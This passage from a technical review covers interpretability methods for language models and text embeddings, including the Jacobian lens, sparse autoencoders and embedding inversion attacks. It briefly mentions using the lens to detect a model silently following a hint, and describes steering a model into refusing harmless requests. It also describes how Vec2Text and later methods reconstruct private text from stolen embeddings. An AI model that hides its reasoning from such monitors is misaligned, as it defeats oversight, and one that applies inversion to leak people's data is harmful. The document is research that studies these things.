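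They also followed paths from one natural activation to another. Partway along, the model amplified small differences, which suggests a boundary between two basins. Artificial activations generally shared one basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins, and moving one token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. This connects the shape of a plateau to the model's behavior. But the direction between these basins came from comparing requests labeled harmful and harmless, so the name "refusal" comes from those labels rather than from the plateau.

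### Pure directions and mixtures

Labelled examples also provide better candidate features. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for paired texts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built such directions for gender, wealth, language, verb tense and other properties, from at least 30 pairs each. They rotated an early activation towards one of these directions and recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer first passed a threshold, called the plateau-breaking angle.

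They did not simply ask which directions had the largest effects. Sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions, so a threshold that suited one was useless for another. They set a threshold for each pair of directions and compared moving along either one with moving along a mixture. If r₁ and r₂ are the amounts of movement along the two directions when the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone, they fitted

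r₁ᵖ + r₂ᵖ = 1

When p is 2, splitting a movement between two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as putting it all into one. Sensitivity then can't distinguish the two original directions from mixtures of them, just as equal noise can't distinguish an embedding from a rotated copy. When p is greater than 2, a movement split between the two directions has to go further to leave the plateau than a movement along just one. Error correction that protects individual features should produce this pattern, because a split movement shifts each feature by only part of the total.

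Across six language models, p was about 2.3 for contrastive directions. It was between 2 and 2.3 for autoencoder features and for directions found by searching for the largest downstream effect, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 for directions rotated further away from them.

The effect is small, however. According to the formula, the required movement along an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the movement along either one. With p = 2.3 that is 1.046, or less than 5% further. The control directions make the result more convincing than its size alone would, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that they can't confirm or rule out this kind of error correction in real models without knowing the models' true features.

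### From a nudge to a list of words

The experiments so far measure only the size of each response. A nudge also makes some words more likely and others less likely, and the Jacobian lens uses these changes to describe an activation in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

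A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the model's final vector per unit of change in one number of an earlier vector. For a given layer, the method averages these tables over 1,000 texts, over every token position, and over the effects on that position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

To interpret an activation h from that layer, the researcher multiplies it by J and applies the model's own final steps:

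lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Averaging a nudge's effects over many texts helps separate a concept from its use in one context. Suppose a nudge along some direction makes "spider" and "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but "spider" and "silk" more likely in an article about thread. In the average, "spider" stays strong and the other words fade. This can still work on a plateau, where small nudges have little effect, because the ranking depends on the relative sizes of the effects.

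Without J, the calculation is the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens adds a correction fitted to the model's final predictions. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, explains why slopes may work better than such a fit. A fitted map captures what usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, including conclusions the model hasn't reached yet, whereas a slope measures how a little more of the concept would change the model's output. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate steps.

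In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

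The "spider" direction might work only because it already contains some of "eight". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs. The evidence was less clear when Nanda's team reproduced the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, because the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined.

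Directions with large effects on the output can account for little of an activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for various concepts into a part made from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variance. When they asked the model to think of something in a category and name it, swapping the first part for another item's brought the new item into the top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

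A word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, though only the author question depended on it.

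The result of an accuracy test here would also depend on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, the model answered almost none of the questions that involved a hidden intermediate step, but its sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. They did not remove the directions for tokens that the intact model was about to produce, so the failures were not simply due to blocking the answer.

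The lens has other limits:

- It has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and some concepts may have no clear token at all.
- Its output is a list of words, without the relations between them.
- In roughly the first third of the model the lists are mostly noise, and it isn't known whether those layers lack such content or the method fails to find it.
- Some lists from later layers make no sense to people either.

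Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and misreport others, because an average slope is a crude approximation. In a comment on the review, a reader described using the lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

The method also requires later layers that produce words, and a finished text embedding has no such layers after it. The slopes of a linear classifier applied to the embedding would just be the classifier's weights, which are not linked to any words.

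### Changing one example and tracing the effect

A researcher can also slightly change the model's weights, rather than an activation, and observe which other predictions change. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) does this by training a language model on a single false example. For instance, the model might be trained to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks", then tested to see whether "glam" has also become more likely in "The duck led her ducklings" or in a sentence about eating duck. If the model represents the bird and the food differently, the change should spread mainly to other sentences about the bird.

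They measure the spread, or transfer, as the change in the log odds of "glam" against "duck":

transfer = log [p(glam)/p(duck)] after training − log [p(glam)/p(duck)] before training

If the odds in a new sentence rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the transfer is log 100, or about 4.6. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent, the transfer from example i to example j is approximately

η gᵢ·gⱼ

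where η is the step size and gᵢ and gⱼ list how strongly each of the model's weights affects the log odds in the two examples. Transfer is therefore large when the examples depend on the same weights in the same way. (Rozner and Shain generally used one to five steps of a more elaborate training method, so the formula is only a guide.)

They tested whether models distinguish the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller", and whether models tell apart the senses of 20 nouns. The table gives the AUC for telling whether two examples are of the same kind, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns use the cosine similarity of the activations instead of transfer.

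| Test and model | Transfer, trained | Transfer, untrained | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-er", RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.657 |
| "-er", ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.722 |
| Word senses, RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| Word senses, ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Transfer separates the examples about as well as cosine similarity does at its best layer, even though the researchers chose that layer with hindsight. Transfer also shows that changing one use of a word or suffix affects other uses of the same kind, which similarity between activations can't show. The near-chance scores for untrained models are also reassuring, because methods that search for an effective direction can succeed even in random weights, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

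The untrained models showed some transfer, but it came from shared tokens. In RoBERTa-large with random weights, transfer between examples that shared a token averaged 2.6 when they were of the same kind and 3.3 when they were of different kinds. Without a shared token, it was close to zero. In the trained model, transfer averaged 1.73 between examples of the same kind and almost zero between examples of different kinds.

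A harder test used sentences such as "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Linguists disagree about how much constructions of this type have in common. Rozner and Shain changed the ending of one sentence and measured the effect on other constructions, using words absent from the training example. Their control was a nearly identical sentence without the gap, "I know that the man liked him". In the language model Pythia 1.4B, changes spread about equally to sentences with and without a gap until step 512 of the model's original training. The spread had begun to differ by step 2,000, and by the end of training it was much stronger for sentences with a gap.

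These changes hardly affected the model's overall performance. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, rose from 23.58 to 23.60. Comparing individual cases still showed which sentences the model treats alike, information that an overall score does not provide.

The result is still only as informative as the researcher's choice of cases to compare and controls to include. Results were also weaker for words split into several tokens. Because the training can alter every weight in the model, transfer can show that two sentences share a representation but not which layer holds it or how to change it.

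## Rewriting the vector in coordinates people can read

Most of the methods so far start from a property or set of examples that the researcher has chosen. If every coordinate of an embedding had a clear meaning, anyone could read off what the embedding encodes, including properties nobody had thought to test for. Some researchers have tried to produce such coordinates by training a second network to find them, then naming them afterwards. Others write the names first, as yes/no questions, and then work out each text's answers.

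### More features than coordinates

Sometimes a rotation is enough to make the coordinates readable. For example, rotating the invented embedding of sentiment and length back by 45 degrees gives each property its own coordinate again. But no rotation can do this for every property if there are more properties than coordinates. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks usually have many more properties, or features, than coordinates, and represent each feature by a direction.

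In a space of 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a far larger number can be nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.04. If an embedding is the sum of the directions of its active features, multiplying it by one of those directions gives that feature's own strength plus a little interference from each of the others. With k other features active at strength 1, the typical size of the interference is

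√(k/768)

The typical interference is 0.16 with 20 active features and 1.6 with 2,000. With 20, a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly report about one absent feature in 1,000. With 2,000, the interference would be larger than the signal. A network can therefore represent a very large number of features as long as each text activates only a few of them. Language seems to suit this, since any one sentence mentions only a few topics.

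A readable version of such an embedding needs more numbers than the original, with most of them zero for any one input.

### Learning the new coordinates

A sparse autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers, a, from a vector x and then tries to rebuild x from the list. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

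x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and σ is a function that, in the simplest version, turns negative values into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and each number in a is the strength of one feature in this input. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise a loss, which commonly has the form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

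The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Training keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the sum by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions. Some versions drop the sum and instead keep only the k largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

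In the smallest case of superposition, one coordinate x holds the first feature minus the second. An autoencoder can set a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, −x), then rebuild x as a₁ − a₂. The reconstruction is perfect, and each number is active only for its own feature. But when both features are present, x is 0, so both numbers are 0 and the autoencoder misses both features. This mistake doesn't increase the loss, because x is still reconstructed correctly.

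The sparsity penalty can also distort features. Suppose one direction stands for dogs and another, at right angles to it, for whatever sets poodles apart from other dogs. A sentence about a poodle then has the vector (1, 1). Using both features at strength 1 adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (1, 1)/√2 rebuilds the same vector at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours it. The "dog" feature then stays at zero for poodles, and anyone who uses it to count texts about dogs will miss the ones about poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Jiang and colleagues mention it as a weakness of their own method.

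### From word vectors to whole documents

The idea of describing data with a few active elements from a large set is older than language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from the 1990s by Olshausen and Field, who used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. SPINE, the method whose readable word vectors did well on the word intrusion test, applied it to language in 2017. In 2023 two groups applied sparse autoencoders to activations inside language models. Others have since trained them on finished text embeddings, partly to give people more control over search results.

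The new coordinates come without names. Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand from the inputs that activate each one most, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Jiang and colleagues use a method that shows the model ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't. The model then writes a label that fits only the activating phrases, such as "mentions of dogs". Choosing examples at random avoids relying on the strongest ones, which make a feature look more consistent than it is.

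To embed a document, Jiang and colleagues run it through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and apply a sparse autoencoder to the activations at one layer. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had usable descriptions. For each feature, they keep the highest strength it reached at any token. These values form an embedding in which almost every coordinate has a label.

This embedding shows how Llama represents the document, but not how a different encoder, such as the one inside a company's search engine, represents it. To interpret that encoder's embeddings, a researcher would have to train an autoencoder on them.

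Jiang and colleagues tried their embeddings on four tasks:

- **Comparing collections.** They counted how many documents in each collection activated each feature and looked for the largest differences. On films with known genres and on chatbot answers written in known tones, the top features matched the true difference with average scores of 0.75 and 0.8, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. They then compared Grok-4 with nine other chatbots and found that it pointed out ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points. Given a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking about a basket, for example, it remarked that no basket had been mentioned.
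- **Finding unexpected correlations.** They planted ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, including Croatian text full of emojis and baseball rules in slang. The features recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.
- **Clustering by a chosen property.** When they kept only the features to do with step-by-step reasoning, 1,000 solutions to school math problems fell into groups by style, such as those that used "First" and "Then". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time.
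- **Searching by property.** On six collections of 10,000 texts each, the features matched or beat the other methods at finding texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that actually repeated itself.

Comparing collections with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using the embeddings. Much of the saving comes from reusing the labelled embeddings for every later comparison, while a language model has to read the texts again. But the cheaper method still needed language models. Jiang and colleagues had one relabel the 200 features with the largest differences, to guard against bad labels, and another check each finding against the texts. The embeddings also took more computation than ordinary ones, and they worked best on texts similar to the chatbot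 conversations used to train the autoencoder.

The most convincing result came from the training data of a language model called Tulu 3, because the labels led to a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have been wrong. The features linked math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts with "hope" in the answers. This link came from answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data had missed the pattern. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems that had several parts and featured a character, and even for some coding problems.

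### What explanation scores measure

Researchers judge feature descriptions with automatic scores. In a *detection* test, a language model uses a description to pick out the passages that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it checks whether the tokens marked in each passage fit the description. In *simulation*, it predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

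A high score suggests that the description fits the feature, but it doesn't show that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues tested this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomised models, and scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores were often similar, particularly in the larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

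A network with random weights still gives the word "dog" a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models tended to respond to one token or a handful at every depth, whereas features from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A labelled embedding made from a random network would be rather like a bag-of-words vector, which is readable but would not show what a network has learned.

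Someone who only wants to sort documents may not need to know whether a feature came from training, because an accurate label is useful either way. But anyone who wants to know what training put into an embedding needs a comparison with an untrained network, just as a probe needs a comparison with one trained on random labels.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scores are also unstable. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how consistent the scores were for Pythia-160M, a small language model. A value of 1 means all the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features, and a value near 0 means almost none does. The last column is for *purity*, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are limited to one concept.

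| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing different examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A better score reported for a new design may therefore come from the choice of examples. Some differences between collections of text are legitimate, because a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less likely.

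Averages were much steadier than the scores of individual features. The average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. But for most of the scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, the least dependable score here, but they compared averages and got similar results with detection. The instability is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to pick a network's most readable features.

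### Are neurons already readable?

This rewriting is worthwhile only if a network's own units are hard to read. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued that they aren't hard to read. His essay is about neurons, which are the coordinates of layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately.

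The best-known evidence for superposition came from an older image network, InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also reconsiders a circuit he helped find in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could reconstruct it. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

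Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, those networks should instead have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

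He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can mean different things. He attributes much of the remaining mixture to growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

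Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

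*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of one of the Gospels. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, which fits both the program, John the Ripper, and the Gospel author. The neuron's automatic description didn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

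Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In Goodfire's companion paper, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the specialised blocks that one model used for each token raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 other models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Reading 286,000 neurons at one per second would take more than three days. This limits what a person could learn by reading neurons one at a time, though it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the reply did not test.

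The dispute also has limited bearing on embeddings, because a text embedding usually comes from the residual stream, the model's running vector, rather than from the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the residual stream. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and interpreting embeddings could still require a sparse autoencoder or something like it.

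Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made full decomposition less of a priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

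### Questions as coordinates

Choosing the coordinates in advance avoids the problem of naming them later. A question-based embedding uses yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is it about health?", and records each yes as 1 and each no as 0. It also avoids absorption if the answers are correct, because a text about poodles still gets a yes to "Is it about dogs?"

The difficulty is choosing the questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, from November 2026, generates them in stages:

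1. An ordinary encoder embeds about 6.8 million texts, and a program sorts them into 40 clusters. It splits each cluster into five, then does so twice more, giving four levels with nearly 5,000 clusters at the deepest.
2. For each cluster, a language model reads sample texts from inside and outside it. Many of the outside texts come from the three nearest clusters, so the differences are subtle. The model writes ten questions that should get a yes for the texts inside and a no for the others.
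3. A language model answers each question for ten further texts. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. When two questions are nearly the same, the program drops the one with the lower quality.
4. A small network learns to predict the answer to each question, using 100 texts that a language model has already answered.

The networks in the last step take the ordinary embedding rather than the text as input, so each coordinate is the output of a probe. The method therefore rewrites an existing vector, but its coordinates share the weaknesses of probes. For example, a coordinate labelled "medical advice" may instead track a correlated property, such as a question-and-answer format.

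The table compares the results with scores for ordinary embeddings and a simple count of tokens, taken from an earlier paper by Sun and colleagues. AnglE is the method used to train the encoder that the small networks read, so comparing their results with its score shows roughly how much the rewriting loses.

| Embedding | Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
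| Count of tokens | – | 56.22 | 10.61 | 23.95 |
| Questions, level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| OpenAI | – | 82.31 | 43.07 | 58.03 |
| AnglE | – | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

At the deepest level, the question-based embeddings kept about 92% of AnglE's score for sentence similarity and 90% for clustering, but only 56% for retrieval. Ordinary keyword search scored 43.23 on retrieval, well above any of the question-based embeddings. The loss was greatest in specialised collections, such as one set of scientific claims on which the question-based embeddings scored 25.40 and AnglE 74.07. Questions written to distinguish clusters of general text are probably too broad to separate two papers on closely related proteins.

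Reading 13,914 answers is impractical, so the paper measures "cognitive load" by counting the questions answered yes for both texts in a pair. To reduce it, the method replaces each specific question with a more general one from the level above. It uses a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and picks the general question the model rates as most likely to follow from the specific one. Several specific questions often share a general one, so this shortens the list without changing the embedding or its score.

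For many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions implied the general ones, so quite a few of the summaries could still be misleading. The figure may also be too high, because the same model chose the replacements and judged them. Cognitive load counts questions without testing whether people understand them, and the researchers acknowledge that a fuller human evaluation is needed.

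Accuracy and readability also conflict somewhat. In the table, an answer counts as "yes" when its predicted probability is above 0.5. The embeddings perform best with a threshold of about 0.3, but some coordinates are then marked "yes" even though the network assigns a higher probability to "no". A person who checked the text would often disagree with those answers.

### Splitting similarity into named terms

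Named coordinates can explain why two texts are similar, because the dot product has one term for each coordinate:

x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

With yes/no coordinates, each term of the dot product is 1 if both answers are yes and 0 otherwise, so the dot product counts the shared yeses. The hierarchical-question paper gives the answers for a search query asking what level of blood pressure is too low and a passage explaining that 90/60 is normal for many people. If we use only six of the questions, each text has five yeses, so each vector has length √5 and the cosine similarity is the dot product divided by 5.

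| Question | Query | Passage | Contribution to cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to health or medical conditions? | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| In a clinical or educational context? | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| Intended to explain a concept or process? | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| Likely to be used in coursework? | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| Mentions accepted blood pressure thresholds? | No | Yes | 0 |
| Free of alarming or unsafe conditions? | Yes | No | 0 |
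| **Total** | | | **0.8** |

The arithmetic is exact, but each term is only as reliable as the answers used to compute it. A seven-word search query seems unlikely to be used in coursework, yet the question about coursework contributes as much to the total as the one about health. This kind of explanation can reveal mistakes in the embedding, but it may also persuade a reader who doesn't check the answers.

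Any dot product splits into one term per coordinate, whether or not the terms mean anything. In the original embedding of sentiment and length, short praise and long praise have a dot product of 8, with 4 from sentiment and 4 from length. After the 45-degree rotation, the total is still 8, but the terms are now −1 and 9, and we can't tell from either one why the sentences are similar.

One compromise is to give each block of coordinates a readable meaning, though the individual numbers within it remain unreadable. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, which trains an encoder so that the similarity within each block reflects one aspect of meaning, such as negation or quantity. For example, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76, which the block for concepts raises and the block for quantities lowers.

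If neither the coordinates nor the blocks have names, an explanation can refer to the words of the two texts instead. It has to use pairs of words, because a word in one text affects the similarity only through its interaction with the other text. One method starts from an uninformative reference input, moves step by step to the real texts, and adds up how much each pair of tokens contributes to the score along the way. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, the contributions add up to within 0.001 of the similarity score, 0.618. This precision requires some retraining of the encoder, but an approximate version works without it.

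Search systems such as ColBERT don't need this because they keep a separate vector for every token. They match each query token with the most similar document token and add up the similarities, so the score is already a sum over pairs. Opitz and colleagues warn that these vectors also contain information from the surrounding text. A strong match between two of them may therefore be due more to the neighbouring words than to the pair highlighted in the explanation.

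## Translating the vector into text

An embedding made of named features can express only what those features cover. Several groups have trained models to turn a vector into ordinary language, which doesn't have this limit. Some groups try to recover the exact text that produced the vector, which is called embedding inversion. Others try to describe what the vector contains, hoping to learn something about the network that the original text alone doesn't show.

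### Guess, embed, correct

Interest in inversion comes mainly from privacy concerns. Companies often store embeddings of their documents with an outside database service, assuming nobody can turn them back into text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, using a method called Vec2Text. They assume an attacker has a stolen embedding and can embed any text with the same encoder. The attacker tries to find the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one.

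There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Vec2Text starts with a guess. A language model trained on millions of texts and their embeddings writes a first attempt from the vector alone. The encoder embeds this attempt. A second model receives the attempt, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected version. The cycle repeats as often as the attacker likes. The table shows this process for a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass.

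| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

Vec2Text reconstructs a text from its embedding by making a first guess and correcting it over several rounds. On 32-token texts embedded with an encoder called GTR-base, the first guess was almost never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly, and 92% when the program kept several candidates in each round. Accuracy fell sharply on longer texts. With OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Inexact reconstructions can still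 reveal a lot. In a test on clinical notes, the program recovered only 26% of the notes word for word, but 89% of the patients' full names.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiment and got 94%. It also found that the result depends heavily on the inverter. An inverter trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% of 32-token texts from ada-002 embeddings, while Morris and colleagues' purpose-built inverter recovered 60.9%. Since the embeddings encoded the same information in both cases, a recovery rate is a lower limit on what a vector encodes, as is a probe's accuracy.

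In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained new inverters for two commercial encoders and for GTR-base. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and allowed five rounds of correction, with one candidate per round. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Instructions about health | General instructions |
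|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |

Short pieces of code had the lowest rates for every encoder. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once and warn against using the figures to rank encoders by vulnerability. The low scores for GTR-base, which had the 92% result, show how much the settings matter.

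Newer attacks don't need an inverter trained for each encoder. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) had a language model repeatedly propose the next word and kept the partial texts whose embeddings were closest to the target. The results recover the gist better than the wording. Given the embedding of an email about St. Lucie County and a picture that was making money, the method produced an ungrammatical sentence that mentioned St Lucie, printing and the picture making money. GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of the reconstructed emails leaked information, but it was asked only whether they leaked any at all. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later method, Zero2Text, that needs only access to the encoder, with no training or leaked examples.

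### Noise that stops the inverter

Morris and colleagues also tried to protect embeddings with noise. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of GTR-base's 768 coordinates lowered retrieval scores by about 2%, but it reduced the overlap in wording between the original and reconstructed texts to 13% of its former level. Seputis and colleagues got a similar result by rounding each coordinate to 8 bits. On one collection of documents, the retrieval score stayed at 0.281 while the overlap score fell from 59.1 to 19.0.

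The noise hardly affected retrieval, but it kept Vec2Text from recovering most of the wording. It is doubtful that the noise erased that wording from the embeddings, because the inverter had been trained on clean vectors and was not retrained. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training it on noisy vectors might help. Zhang and colleagues report that their search, which doesn't rely on a trained map from vectors to text, remains effective at this noise level.

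A rounded vector also has more than enough capacity to store the text. Specifying any 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, and 768 coordinates of 8 bits each hold 6,144 bits. Much of the damage is probably to the inverter's ability to decode the vector rather than to the information in it, as with the classifiers that recovered after retraining.

### Recoverable but not organised

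Inversion measures how much of the text a vector encodes, but it reveals very little about how the vector is organised. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that if a standard language model's starting weights are random, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activation at the last token is zero. They also found no such matches in billions of comparisons across six models. The guarantee can fail if the model rounds its numbers coarsely.

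The proof holds before training as well as after it, so even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, maps every prompt to its own vector. Being able to recover a text in principle therefore can't be evidence of anything the network has learned.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces it. It then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens it has already recovered. They leave efficient recovery from only the last activation to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

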